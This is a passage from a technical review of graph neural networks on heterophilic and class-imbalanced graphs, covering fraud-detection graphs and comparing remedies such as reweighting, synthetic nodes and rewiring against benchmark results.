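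Ma and colleagues tested the idea by adding links between classes to Cora. They gave each class its own pattern, such as half of its new links to one particular class and half to another. As the links lowered edge homophily from 0.81, a GCN's accuracy first fell and then rose again, reaching 86% at a homophily of 0.25, higher than on the original graph. The recovery weakened as they placed a larger share of the new links at random, and with enough random links accuracy only fell.

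This shows that heterophily can be harmless, but Ma and colleagues chose the new links by looking at the labels, so every added link carried information about class. On real graphs, their GCN beat an MLP on Chameleon (68.0% against 48.1%) and Squirrel (54.5% against 31.7%), but lost to it on Actor and three small graphs of web pages. In Actor, nodes of different classes had neighbourhoods about as similar to each other as nodes of the same class did. Chameleon and Squirrel contain duplicate nodes, which makes the GCN's advantage on those two graphs less convincing.

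Wang, Guo and colleagues sort heterophily patterns into three kinds. A good pattern makes every pair of classes easier to separate, a bad one makes every pair harder to separate, and a mixed one helps some pairs and hurts others. They illustrate this with three synthetic graphs that have five classes and an average degree of 25. In these graphs, 25%, 20% and 18% of a node's neighbours shared its class. A GCN scored 89%, 72% and 60% respectively, and an MLP scored 71%.

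Among real graphs, they classify Cora, Chameleon and a graph of crowd workers as good, Actor as bad, and Squirrel, Amazon-ratings, arxiv-year and a patent graph as mixed. The GCN had higher accuracy than the MLP on three of the four mixed graphs. But they do not report results by class size, and overall accuracy can rise on a mixed graph while a small class becomes harder to separate from a large one.

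Message passing is best suited to graphs made of separate clusters, each containing either a single class or two classes that link only to each other. Rubin and colleagues proved that such graphs maximize their measure of connection within classes over longer paths. In a fraud graph, the minority links mostly to the majority, as in the two-class cluster, but the majority links mostly to itself.

### Fraud graphs

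Fraud detection is the setting where the neighbourhoods of the two classes differ most in homophily, because fraudsters link mainly to benign accounts. From the average homophilies that Zhang and colleagues report, we can calculate how much of the distance between the class means survives one averaging step, $|h_0 + h_1 - 1|$, and set it beside their class homophily variance:

| Graph | Class homophily variance | Mean of $h_0$ and $h_1$ | Distance left after one step |
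|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.164 | 0.590 | 18% |
| BlogCatalog | 0.138 | 0.574 | 15% |
| Amazon | 0.166 | 0.558 | 12% |
| YelpChi | 0.110 | 0.537 | 7% |

YelpChi has the lowest variance of the four fraud and anomaly graphs but loses the most distance, so variance predicts the damage poorly within this group. The Reddit figure is also uncertain because it implies a minority homophily of about 0.18, while Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured it as zero, as noted earlier.

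A standard score for fraud detection is average precision, also known as AUPRC. It measures how well a ranking places fraudsters at the top, and a random ranking scores about the share of fraudsters in the graph. With 40% of the labels, Zhang and colleagues report:

| Method | Amazon | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 35.1 | 23.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 84.7 | 46.8 |
| LightGBM (decision trees, no graph) | 89.3 | 60.1 |
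| HedGe, without the original links | 90.7 | 63.7 |
| HedGe | 92.3 | 70.7 |

HedGe, the paper's own detector, creates new links between nodes with related features and penalises links between classes. Using the original links as well adds 1.6 points on Amazon and 7.0 on YelpChi. The original links are therefore useful, but a plain GCN uses them so badly that it does far worse than decision trees that ignore them.

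The GCN still does poorly on Amazon, even though an average account there has several hundred links. That many links would more than make up for the lost distance between classes if all fraudsters had the same mix of neighbours. Their mixes probably vary, and because the features are already strong, even a small variation hurts the GCN a lot.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the class homophily variance of two ordinary graphs by removing links within one class and adding links from that class to others. Changing 10% of PubMed's links raised its variance from 0.004 to 0.081, and the accuracy of plain GCNs fell markedly. The features stayed the same, so the changed links must have caused the drop. But the change also lowered that class's homophily, so the experiment does not show that the difference in homophily between classes was the cause.

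### Averaging or subtracting

Many fraud detectors compare a node with its neighbours as well as averaging over them. Suppose a network subtracts the neighbours' average from the node's own features. A fraudster among benign accounts then stands out, while a benign account among its own kind ends up near zero. With the same notation as before, a node's expected value becomes $(1-h)(\mu_{own} - \mu_{other})$, and the distance between the class means becomes

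$$(1-h_0) + (1-h_1) = 2 - h_0 - h_1 = 1 - \lambda$$

times the original distance. Averaging keeps a fraction $\lambda$ and removes most of the noise. Subtracting keeps $1-\lambda$ but also keeps the node's own noise. Subtraction should therefore win when $\lambda$ is close to zero, and averaging when it is large.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues built a detector, SAGAD, that combines a low-pass filter (a form of averaging) with a high-pass filter (a form of subtraction). Their results allow a test because they also ran each filter alone on seven graphs. Each training set had 100 labelled nodes, 20 of them anomalies. The table lists each filter's average precision alongside $\lambda$, calculated from the class homophilies the researchers measured.

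| Graph | $\lambda$ | Share of anomalies | Averaging only | Subtracting only | Full SAGAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Finance | 0.52 | 4.6% | 77.1 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| Elliptic | 0.22 | 9.8% | 45.3 | 40.6 | 57.1 |
| Tolokers | 0.16 | 21.8% | 38.0 | 32.1 | 40.5 |
| Amazon | 0.07 | 9.5% | 32.0 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| YelpChi | 0.06 | 14.5% | 16.6 | 22.6 | 27.8 |
| DGraph-Fin | 0.01 | 1.3% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
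| Reddit | −0.01 | 3.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Averaging did better on the three graphs with the highest $\lambda$, and subtracting did better on the other four, as the formula predicts. The differences on Elliptic, DGraph-Fin and Reddit are about as large as the variation between training splits, so the clear evidence is mainly from T-Finance and Amazon.

On Weibo, where anomalies mostly link to each other, a plain GCN scored 86.0, more than any of the 17 other existing methods that Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested, including those designed for fraud. Across all ten graphs, SAGAD averaged 47.9, compared with 42.9 for the best existing method and 29.3 for a GCN. But on Reddit and DGraph-Fin, even SAGAD scored a few points above a random ranking, so a better way of combining neighbours cannot do much there.

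Other recent detectors also do not treat all neighbours alike. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) processes fraudulent and benign neighbours separately, so that the many benign ones do not outweigh the few fraudulent ones. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (2026) uses two filtering paths and passes the combined result to an ensemble of classifiers that handles class imbalance better.

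Within the fraud class, the nodes with the most benign neighbours remain the hardest to find. Liu, Zheng and colleagues divided the anomalies in four graphs into quarters by local homophily. SAGAD's average precision was lower for the least homophilic quarter than for the most homophilic one by 70 points on T-Finance, 47 on Amazon and 35 on Weibo. On each of these graphs, at least one older detector had a smaller gap, so SAGAD's advantage lies more in better overall detection than in detecting hidden and obvious fraudsters more equally.

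## Which remedies reduce the bias, and what do they show about its cause?

Giving minority nodes more weight in the loss removes most of the bias that common benchmarks measure, unless a class has only a handful of labels. More elaborate remedies usually raise scores by a few more points. The benchmarks create most of their imbalance by withholding labels, so they give much better evidence about the effect of scarce labels than about the disadvantage that a small class has in the graph itself.

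### Changing the loss

Class reweighting multiplies each labelled node's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the number of labels in its class. With 10 minority and 100 majority labels, each minority node counts ten times as much as each majority node. This moves the decision boundary back to where it would be if both classes had the same total weight.

In the worked graph, as calculated earlier, reweighting leads the network to classify 26 more minority nodes correctly and about 110 fewer majority nodes correctly. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, but macro-F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.70 because the additional majority nodes misclassified as minority lower the minority class's F1.

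ReNode, the method that Chen, Lin and colleagues built on their Totoro score, also considers where a labelled node lies. It ranks the labelled nodes from the lowest score (far from other classes) to the highest, and gives node $v$ the weight

$$w_v = w_{min} + \frac{w_{max}-w_{min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,\text{rank}(v)}{|\mathcal{L}|}\right).$$

With the common settings $w_{min} = 0.5$ and $w_{max} = 1.5$, the weight falls from 1.5 for the node farthest from a class boundary to 1.0 for the middle-ranked node and 0.5 for the closest. ReNode can multiply this weight by a class weight if the classes have different numbers of labels.

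The gain from correcting only for the positions of labelled nodes seems to be small. *IGL-Bench* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 methods for imbalanced graphs, tested ReNode on nine graphs with labelled nodes in deliberately bad positions. ReNode's accuracy ranged from 1.0 point below a plain GCN's to 2.9 points above.

TAM, from Song, Park and Yang, addresses the false positives described earlier, where compensating for scarce minority labels led networks to misclassify majority nodes near badly placed minority nodes. Balanced softmax, a common way to compensate, adds the logarithm of each class's label count to that class's score during training. If the minority class has 10 labels and the majority class has 100, a minority node's score for its own class must then exceed its majority-class score by an extra 2.3 to reach the same loss.

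TAM adjusts this margin for each labelled node with two terms. One compares the classes among the node's neighbours with the average for its class. The other measures whether its neighbourhood is more typical of another class. In the worked graph, a typical minority node has one minority neighbour in three. A labelled minority node with three majority neighbours deviates from that and resembles a majority node, so TAM gives it a smaller margin. Training then pushes the network less strongly to classify the surrounding nodes as minority.

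### Adding synthetic nodes

GraphSMOTE raises the number of minority labels by creating new nodes:

1. An encoder computes representations for all nodes.
2. For a labelled minority node, the method finds the nearest labelled node of the same class and places a new node at a random point between the two representations.
3. An edge predictor, which has learned to reconstruct the existing edges, links the new node to the graph.
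4. A classifier trains on the real and the synthetic nodes together.

Creating synthetic minority nodes by interpolating between labelled ones gives the minority more weight but little new information. If a class has two labelled nodes, every synthetic node lies on the line between them, and the expected average of the synthetic nodes is the midpoint of the original two. The estimate of the minority's mean is therefore no more precise than before.

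GraphENS creates synthetic minority nodes by mixing a minority node with a node from any class and drawing the new node's neighbours from those of both. It masks the features that matter most to the prediction for the other node, so that the synthetic node keeps its minority character. The network therefore trains on minority nodes in many surroundings and cannot simply memorise a few neighbourhoods. GraphSHA also mixes in nodes from other classes, to produce hard examples near the class boundary, but it takes the new edges only from the minority node's side, which limits how far the minority label spreads into the other class.

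Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on graphs where each minority class had a tenth as many labels as each majority class. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a GCN.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.6% | 37.6% | 64.2% |
| Duplicating minority nodes | 59.5% | 39.2% | 65.0% |
| Class weights | 67.7% | 42.5% | 71.2% |
| ReNode | 66.6% | 42.6% | 71.5% |
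| GraphSMOTE | 68.0% | 45.1% | 74.0% |
| GraphENS | 70.1% | 56.0% | 73.7% |

Duplicating the labelled nodes hardly helps, and on Cora it makes results worse. GraphENS beats class weights by 13.5 points on CiteSeer, where each minority class has only two labels and weighting adds no new information. This supports Park, Song and Yang's view that overfitting to the neighbours of minority nodes is a large part of the problem, at least when labels are this scarce.

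### Choosing which nodes to train on

Class reweighting gives every labelled node in a class the same weight, although some are outliers. *NodeImport* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that decides at each training step which nodes are worth using. The method sets aside a small "meta-set" of representative labelled nodes, chosen by clustering, with the same number from each class. A node is worth using if training on it would improve predictions on the meta-set.

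Testing this literally would mean a separate update for each node. For a linear message-passing network, they approximate the usefulness of node $v$ by

$$\eta_v \approx \kappa \sum_{m} (\mathbf{c}_v \cdot \mathbf{c}_m)\,\big((\mathbf{p}_m - \mathbf{y}_m)\cdot(\mathbf{p}_v - \mathbf{y}_v)\big),$$

where $m$ runs over the meta-set, $\mathbf{c}$ is a node's averaged features, $\mathbf{p}$ its predicted probabilities, $\mathbf{y}$ its true label as a vector of zeros and a one, and $\kappa$ the learning rate. The method trains on $v$ only if $\eta_v > 0$.

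Suppose the meta-set has one majority node and one minority node, and the network gives their true classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. A labelled majority node with a probability of 0.8 for its true class then has an error product of +0.04 with the majority meta-node and −0.28 with the minority one. NodeImport sums these products, weighted by the similarity of the nodes' averaged features. If the labelled node is equally similar to both meta-nodes, the sum is negative and NodeImport drops it. If it is a tenth as similar to the minority meta-node as to the majority one, the sum is +0.012 and NodeImport keeps it. The method therefore tends to drop majority nodes in mixed neighbourhoods while the network predicts the minority class poorly.

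On Cora, with an imbalance ratio of 50 among the labels, this filter alone raised a GCN's balanced accuracy from 75.4% to 79.9%. It did not help GraphSAGE on Amazon Photo, a graph of products, where balanced accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.6%. The full method also adds synthetic and unlabelled nodes, which account for nearly all of its gain. On Cora, balanced accuracy was 83.9% with these nodes alone and 83.7% with the filter as well.

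### Training on unlabelled nodes

Self-training uses some of the network's own predictions for unlabelled nodes as training labels. These nodes are plentiful and have real neighbourhoods, so self-training doesn't need the artificial edges that connect synthetic nodes to the graph. But a biased network assigns too few nodes to the minority class, and training on those predictions can reinforce the bias.

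Chen, He and colleagues tested GRAND, an older method that uses unlabelled nodes without correcting for imbalance. On Cora at an imbalance ratio of 50, the F1 of the smallest class was 14.8 with GRAND, compared with 53.6 with an ordinary GraphSAGE network. NodeImport applies the usefulness test to each predicted label, and its use of unlabelled nodes raised a GCN's balanced accuracy from 75.4% to 81.1%.

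Yan and colleagues' work on geometric imbalance selects unlabelled nodes by their position among the representations. The clustering described earlier gives each unlabelled node a second label that does not come from the classifier. The method keeps only nodes whose two labels agree, ranks them partly by how close they are to their class centre, and discards ambiguous ones. A node is ambiguous if it is almost equally close to two centres, for example at distances 1.0 and 1.1. The filter matters most for minority classes, because averaging over neighbours tends to leave their nodes between centres. As a result, the minority nodes with the most neighbours from other classes are the least likely to become training examples.

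### Changing the graph

BAT, the remedy that Liu and colleagues derived from their theorems on foreign neighbours and unreachable labels, adds one virtual node per class and links doubtful nodes to them. At each training step:

1. The network predicts a class for every node. A node's uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of its predicted class.
2. The method divides this by the ratio of the largest class's label count to the predicted class's label count. The result is the node's risk.
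3. It estimates which other class the node might belong to, either from the remaining probabilities or from the predicted classes of the neighbours.
4. Each virtual node takes the average features of the nodes that the network assigns to its class.
5. A node whose risk is above the average for its predicted class gets a link to another class's virtual node, with a probability equal to the excess risk times the estimate from step 3.

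For example, a node that the network assigns to the majority with probability 0.6 has a risk of 0.4. If the majority's average risk is 0.1 and there are only two classes, the node gets a link to the minority's virtual node with probability 0.3. The virtual edges added at most 3.7% to the edge count on five graphs, and each round of augmentation took 5 to 32 milliseconds.

Gains in balanced accuracy from adding BAT to other methods, at a label ratio of 10, were:

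| Method that BAT extends | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +8.2 | +17.8 | +3.4 |
| Duplicating minority nodes | +14.7 | +19.6 | +7.9 |
| Class weights | +4.4 | +15.9 | +2.2 |
| GraphENS | +2.5 | +6.7 | +3.2 |

BAT also narrowed the differences in accuracy between classes. On PubMed, the standard deviation of the class accuracies, averaged over seven training methods, fell from 23.2 to 9.9 points.

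These gains did not carry over when Chen, He and colleagues applied BAT to a GCN at a ratio of 50, where balanced accuracy changed by −0.9 to +2.6 points on five graphs. Their training splits for the citation graphs have far more labelled nodes than those Liu and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

GraphSB adds edges between real nodes. Wang and colleagues first train an MLP on the features and look for nodes whose most likely class is a majority class and whose second most likely class is a minority class with a probability above 0.25. They keep only those whose neighbours' predictions favour the minority classes. They then link each one to the most similar labelled node of its minority class, provided that their similarity exceeds the labelled node's average similarity to its existing neighbours. The method then diffuses representations over the new graph, ten times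 by default, each time replacing 15% of a node's representation with a neighbour average. Finally, it adds synthetic nodes.

On Cora at a label ratio of 10, GraphSB reached an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.903 for GraphMixup, the synthesis method it builds on, and 0.843 for ordinary training. AUC measures how well the scores rank nodes of a class above the others. Adding GraphSB's two structural steps to four other synthesis methods raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on Cora, 6.6 on CiteSeer and 3.2 on Amazon Computers. IceBerg, a self-training method, gained 2.6, 4.1 and 1.3 points in the same test, and TAM gained less than 1 point.

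The edge rule does not fit the problem the paper's theory describes. Averaging does the most harm to minority nodes with mostly majority neighbours, but the rule applies only to minority nodes with more minority than majority neighbours. In the worked graph, only about 18% of minority nodes meet this condition, so the rule would skip most of those that need help. The ablation is consistent with this. The added edges alone gave marginal gains on Cora and Wiki-CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science, although they helped substantially on CoraFull, a larger citation graph with 70 classes. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the milder imbalance of the first two graphs.

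Diffusion also mixes the classes. With plain averages on the worked graph, each diffusion step would multiply the distance between the class means by $1 - 0.15(1 - 0.31) \approx 0.90$. Ten steps would leave about 34% of the original distance, almost the same as one ordinary averaging step, but each node would draw on many more nodes, so less noise would remain.

BRIDGE, the rewiring method from Rubin and colleagues' paper on signal and noise, replaces the graph more thoroughly. It trains a first network to predict every node's class, draws new graphs in which the predicted classes form the kinds of clusters that are optimal under their theorem, and trains a second network on those graphs. BRIDGE classified nodes almost perfectly on synthetic graphs at every level of homophily. But relying on the first network's predictions to draw the new edges is risky for small classes. If the first network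 had the worked graph's 59% minority error from training on proportional labels, 59 of the 100 minority nodes would join the majority's clusters, and averaging there would make them look even more like majority nodes.

### Comparing the remedies

Methods are hard to compare across papers because the splits differ. Within one set of splits, at a label ratio of 50, Chen, He and colleagues report these balanced accuracies for a GCN:

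| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Amazon Photo | Amazon Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 78.1% | 66.9% |
| Class weights | 81.7% | 61.0% | 81.1% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| ReNode | 81.2% | 60.5% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Balanced softmax | 81.9% | 64.9% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced softmax with TAM | 82.4% | 64.9% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 77.8% |
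| GraphENS | 82.2% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% | 86.8% |
| GraphSHA | 83.4% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| NodeImport | 83.7% | 65.1% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

NodeImport has the highest score on every graph, but class weights alone provide between 69% and 91% of its gain over ordinary training. ReNode stays within half a point of class weights on all of them, so its position weights add no visible improvement. TAM lowers the score of balanced softmax by 8.5 points on Amazon Computers.

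Raising the minority's F1 does not always lower the majority's. In a per-class comparison on Cora with GraphSAGE, class weights raised the F1 of the smallest class from 53.6 to 65.9 and that of the largest from 81.4 to 84.1. NodeImport raised them to 74.1 and 87.1. The F1 of the largest class can rise because fewer minority nodes are misclassified into it. In this experiment, the labels were also much more skewed than the graph, where class sizes differ by a factor of about 4.5, so the uncorrected boundary was too far toward the minority even for overall accuracy.

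IGL-Bench compares more methods under one protocol. To study class imbalance between nodes, Qin and colleagues ran ten algorithms on nine graphs, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The number of labels falls exponentially from the largest class to the smallest, and the total stays the same at every imbalance ratio. On Cora, the smallest class has 5 labels and the largest has 100 at a ratio of 20, while at a ratio of 100 they have 2 and 200.

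At a ratio of 20, every algorithm was more accurate than a plain GCN on at least five graphs. The results are less favourable on graphs whose classes are naturally very unequal in size, and when all three scores are compared. Each cell gives accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1.

| Method | Labels | Amazon Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | equal | 79.3 / 87.2 / 68.4 | 45.9 / 45.9 / 27.5 |
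| GCN | ratio 20 | 75.1 / 40.9 / 39.1 | 59.8 / 37.4 / 33.9 |
| GraphENS | ratio 20 | 80.7 / 86.0 / 77.9 | 53.2 / 41.8 / 30.2 |
| GraphMixup | ratio 20 | 86.2 / 82.9 / 81.5 | 56.1 / 39.7 / 32.4 |
| TAM | ratio 20 | 81.3 / 86.2 / 78.1 | 53.5 / 41.9 / 30.3 |
| GraphSHA | ratio 20 | 82.7 / 77.0 / 75.4 | 60.3 / 35.9 / 32.1 |

On Amazon Computers, the plain GCN has an accuracy of 75.1% but a balanced accuracy of only 40.9%, and the remedies greatly improve accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1. On ogbn-arxiv, six of the ten algorithms ran out of memory or time. Of the four that finished, only GraphSHA beat the GCN's accuracy, by half a point, and its balanced accuracy was lower than the GCN's. The other three raised balanced accuracy by 2 to 5 points but lost 4 to 7 points of accuracy. None matched the GCN's macro-F1. On this graph, which has many small classes, the remedies mostly exchange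 errors on small classes for errors on large ones, as in the worked graph.

The gains were also smaller on the three heterophilic graphs. At a ratio of 20, the best method beat the GCN's balanced accuracy by 7 points on Chameleon, 6 on Squirrel and 5 on Actor, compared with 11 on Cora and 45 on Amazon Computers. However, the GCN scored only 21% to 28% on these graphs even with equal labels, so imbalance could not lower its score much further towards the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. In the benchmark's experiments on degree, which also use equal labels per class, the GCN reached 50% to 53% accuracy on Chameleon, about twice its accuracy here. The class-imbalance experiments therefore probably used a poorly tuned GCN on these graphs, and they are weak evidence about which remedy suits heterophily.

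### How benchmarks create imbalance

Researchers usually create imbalance by limiting the labels of some classes. In the step design, which Liu and colleagues used on PubMed, half of the classes lose most of their labels. In the long-tailed design, the label count falls gradually from class to class. Both designs change where training places the boundary and how well a network can learn each class, but they often leave class sizes, local homophily and degree unchanged.

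The classes with few labels may not be small. Wang and colleagues designate the last half of the classes, rounded up, as the minority. In Cora's usual numbering, those four classes would include the largest one, which holds 818 of the 2,708 papers. A method that does well on this test has handled a class with few labels but many nodes, unlike the small topic in the library.

The IGL-Bench results show how much of the problem is due to missing labels. The table compares the balanced accuracy of a GCN trained with equal numbers of labels per class, a GCN trained at an imbalance ratio of 100, and the best of the ten remedies at that ratio.

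| Graph | GCN, equal labels | GCN, ratio 100 | Best remedy, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.0% | 48.0% | 75.1% |
| CiteSeer | 62.6% | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| PubMed | 83.1% | 43.0% | 79.0% |
| Amazon Computers | 87.2% | 22.8% | 85.8% |
| Amazon Photo | 89.7% | 25.1% | 90.2% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 45.9% | 30.2% | 40.6% |

The graph is the same in all three columns, so the GCN loses 16 to 65 points only because the researchers skewed the labels. On the first five graphs, the best remedy recovers at least 85% of that loss, but it beats the plain GCN with equal labels only on Amazon Photo, by half a point.

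By comparison, skewing the degrees of the labelled nodes lowered accuracy only slightly. With equal labels per class on Cora, Qin and colleagues raised the ratio between the average degrees of well-connected and poorly connected training nodes from 2.0 to 6.7, and the GCN's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.7%. This experiment too changed only which nodes had labels, so it does not measure how degree affects the test nodes.

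### What does a successful remedy prove?

A remedy's success is good evidence about a cause only if the remedy changes only that cause. Class weights come closest, because they change how much each class counts in training and leave the graph unchanged. Their large gains show that unequal label counts cause much of the bias in these benchmarks, but do not rule out a contribution from the graph, since the weights could help just as much in a network that does not use it.

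BAT is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues present it as a remedy that works without class rebalancing, but its risk score divides by label counts. Suppose the network assigns one node to the majority and another to the minority, both with probability 0.6. At a label ratio of 10, the first has a risk of 0.4 and the second a risk of 0.04. BAT therefore mostly links nodes with uncertain majority predictions to other classes, which moves nodes toward the minority much as a shifted decision boundary would. It also draws new links at every training step, so each node's neighbourhood keeps changing. That could reduce memorisation, which would explain why BAT helps most where duplicated minority nodes make memorisation likely and least on top of GraphENS, which already varies the neighbours.

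Liu and colleagues report that BAT improved accuracy on minority nodes with many neighbours from other classes and on those far from any labelled node of their own class, as their explanation predicts. But these nodes had the highest error rates to begin with, so almost any change that favours the minority would also help them.

A better test is whether a remedy still helps when all classes have the same number of labels. If having few nodes in the graph harms a class, equal label counts do not remove that harm, so a remedy for it should still raise accuracy. In this setting, GraphENS and GraphSHA had the same balanced accuracy on Cora as the plain GCN (79.98%), because they synthesise nodes only to even out the label counts. TAM gained 1 point on Cora and lost 6 on PubMed.

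The plain GCN's scores with equal labels are more informative, because accuracy would be higher than balanced accuracy if the network did better on large classes. On Amazon Computers, where the largest class has about 18 times as many products as the smallest, accuracy was 79.3% and balanced accuracy was 87.2%, so the network correctly classified a larger share of the products in small classes than in large ones. The two scores were equal on ogbn-arxiv and within half a point on Cora and PubMed. Accuracy was clearly higher only on CiteSeer, by 4 points.

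When every class has the same number of labels, the small classes in most of these graphs do not have lower accuracy than the large ones, but the network assigns too many nodes from large classes to them. That is why macro-F1 on Amazon Computers was 68.4% with equal labels, compared with the 81.5% that GraphMixup reached with labels at a ratio of 20, close to the graph's own proportions.

GraphSB's results on ogbn-arxiv are the strongest sign that the bias has a cause beyond label counts. Wang and colleagues trained on at most 20 nodes per class and tested on equal numbers of nodes from each class, so every class counts equally toward their accuracy. Class weights raised accuracy only from 21.9% to 22.7%, while the two structural steps raised it to 36.4%. Adding class weights to those steps brought no further gain. This fits the earlier finding that correcting the scores had no effect on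 the same graph.

The structural steps add edges for minority classes, but they also let every node draw on a much larger neighbourhood, which helps any network with few labels. Separating the two explanations would require testing a version with diffusion but no added edges on this graph, and a version with the same number of labels in every class.
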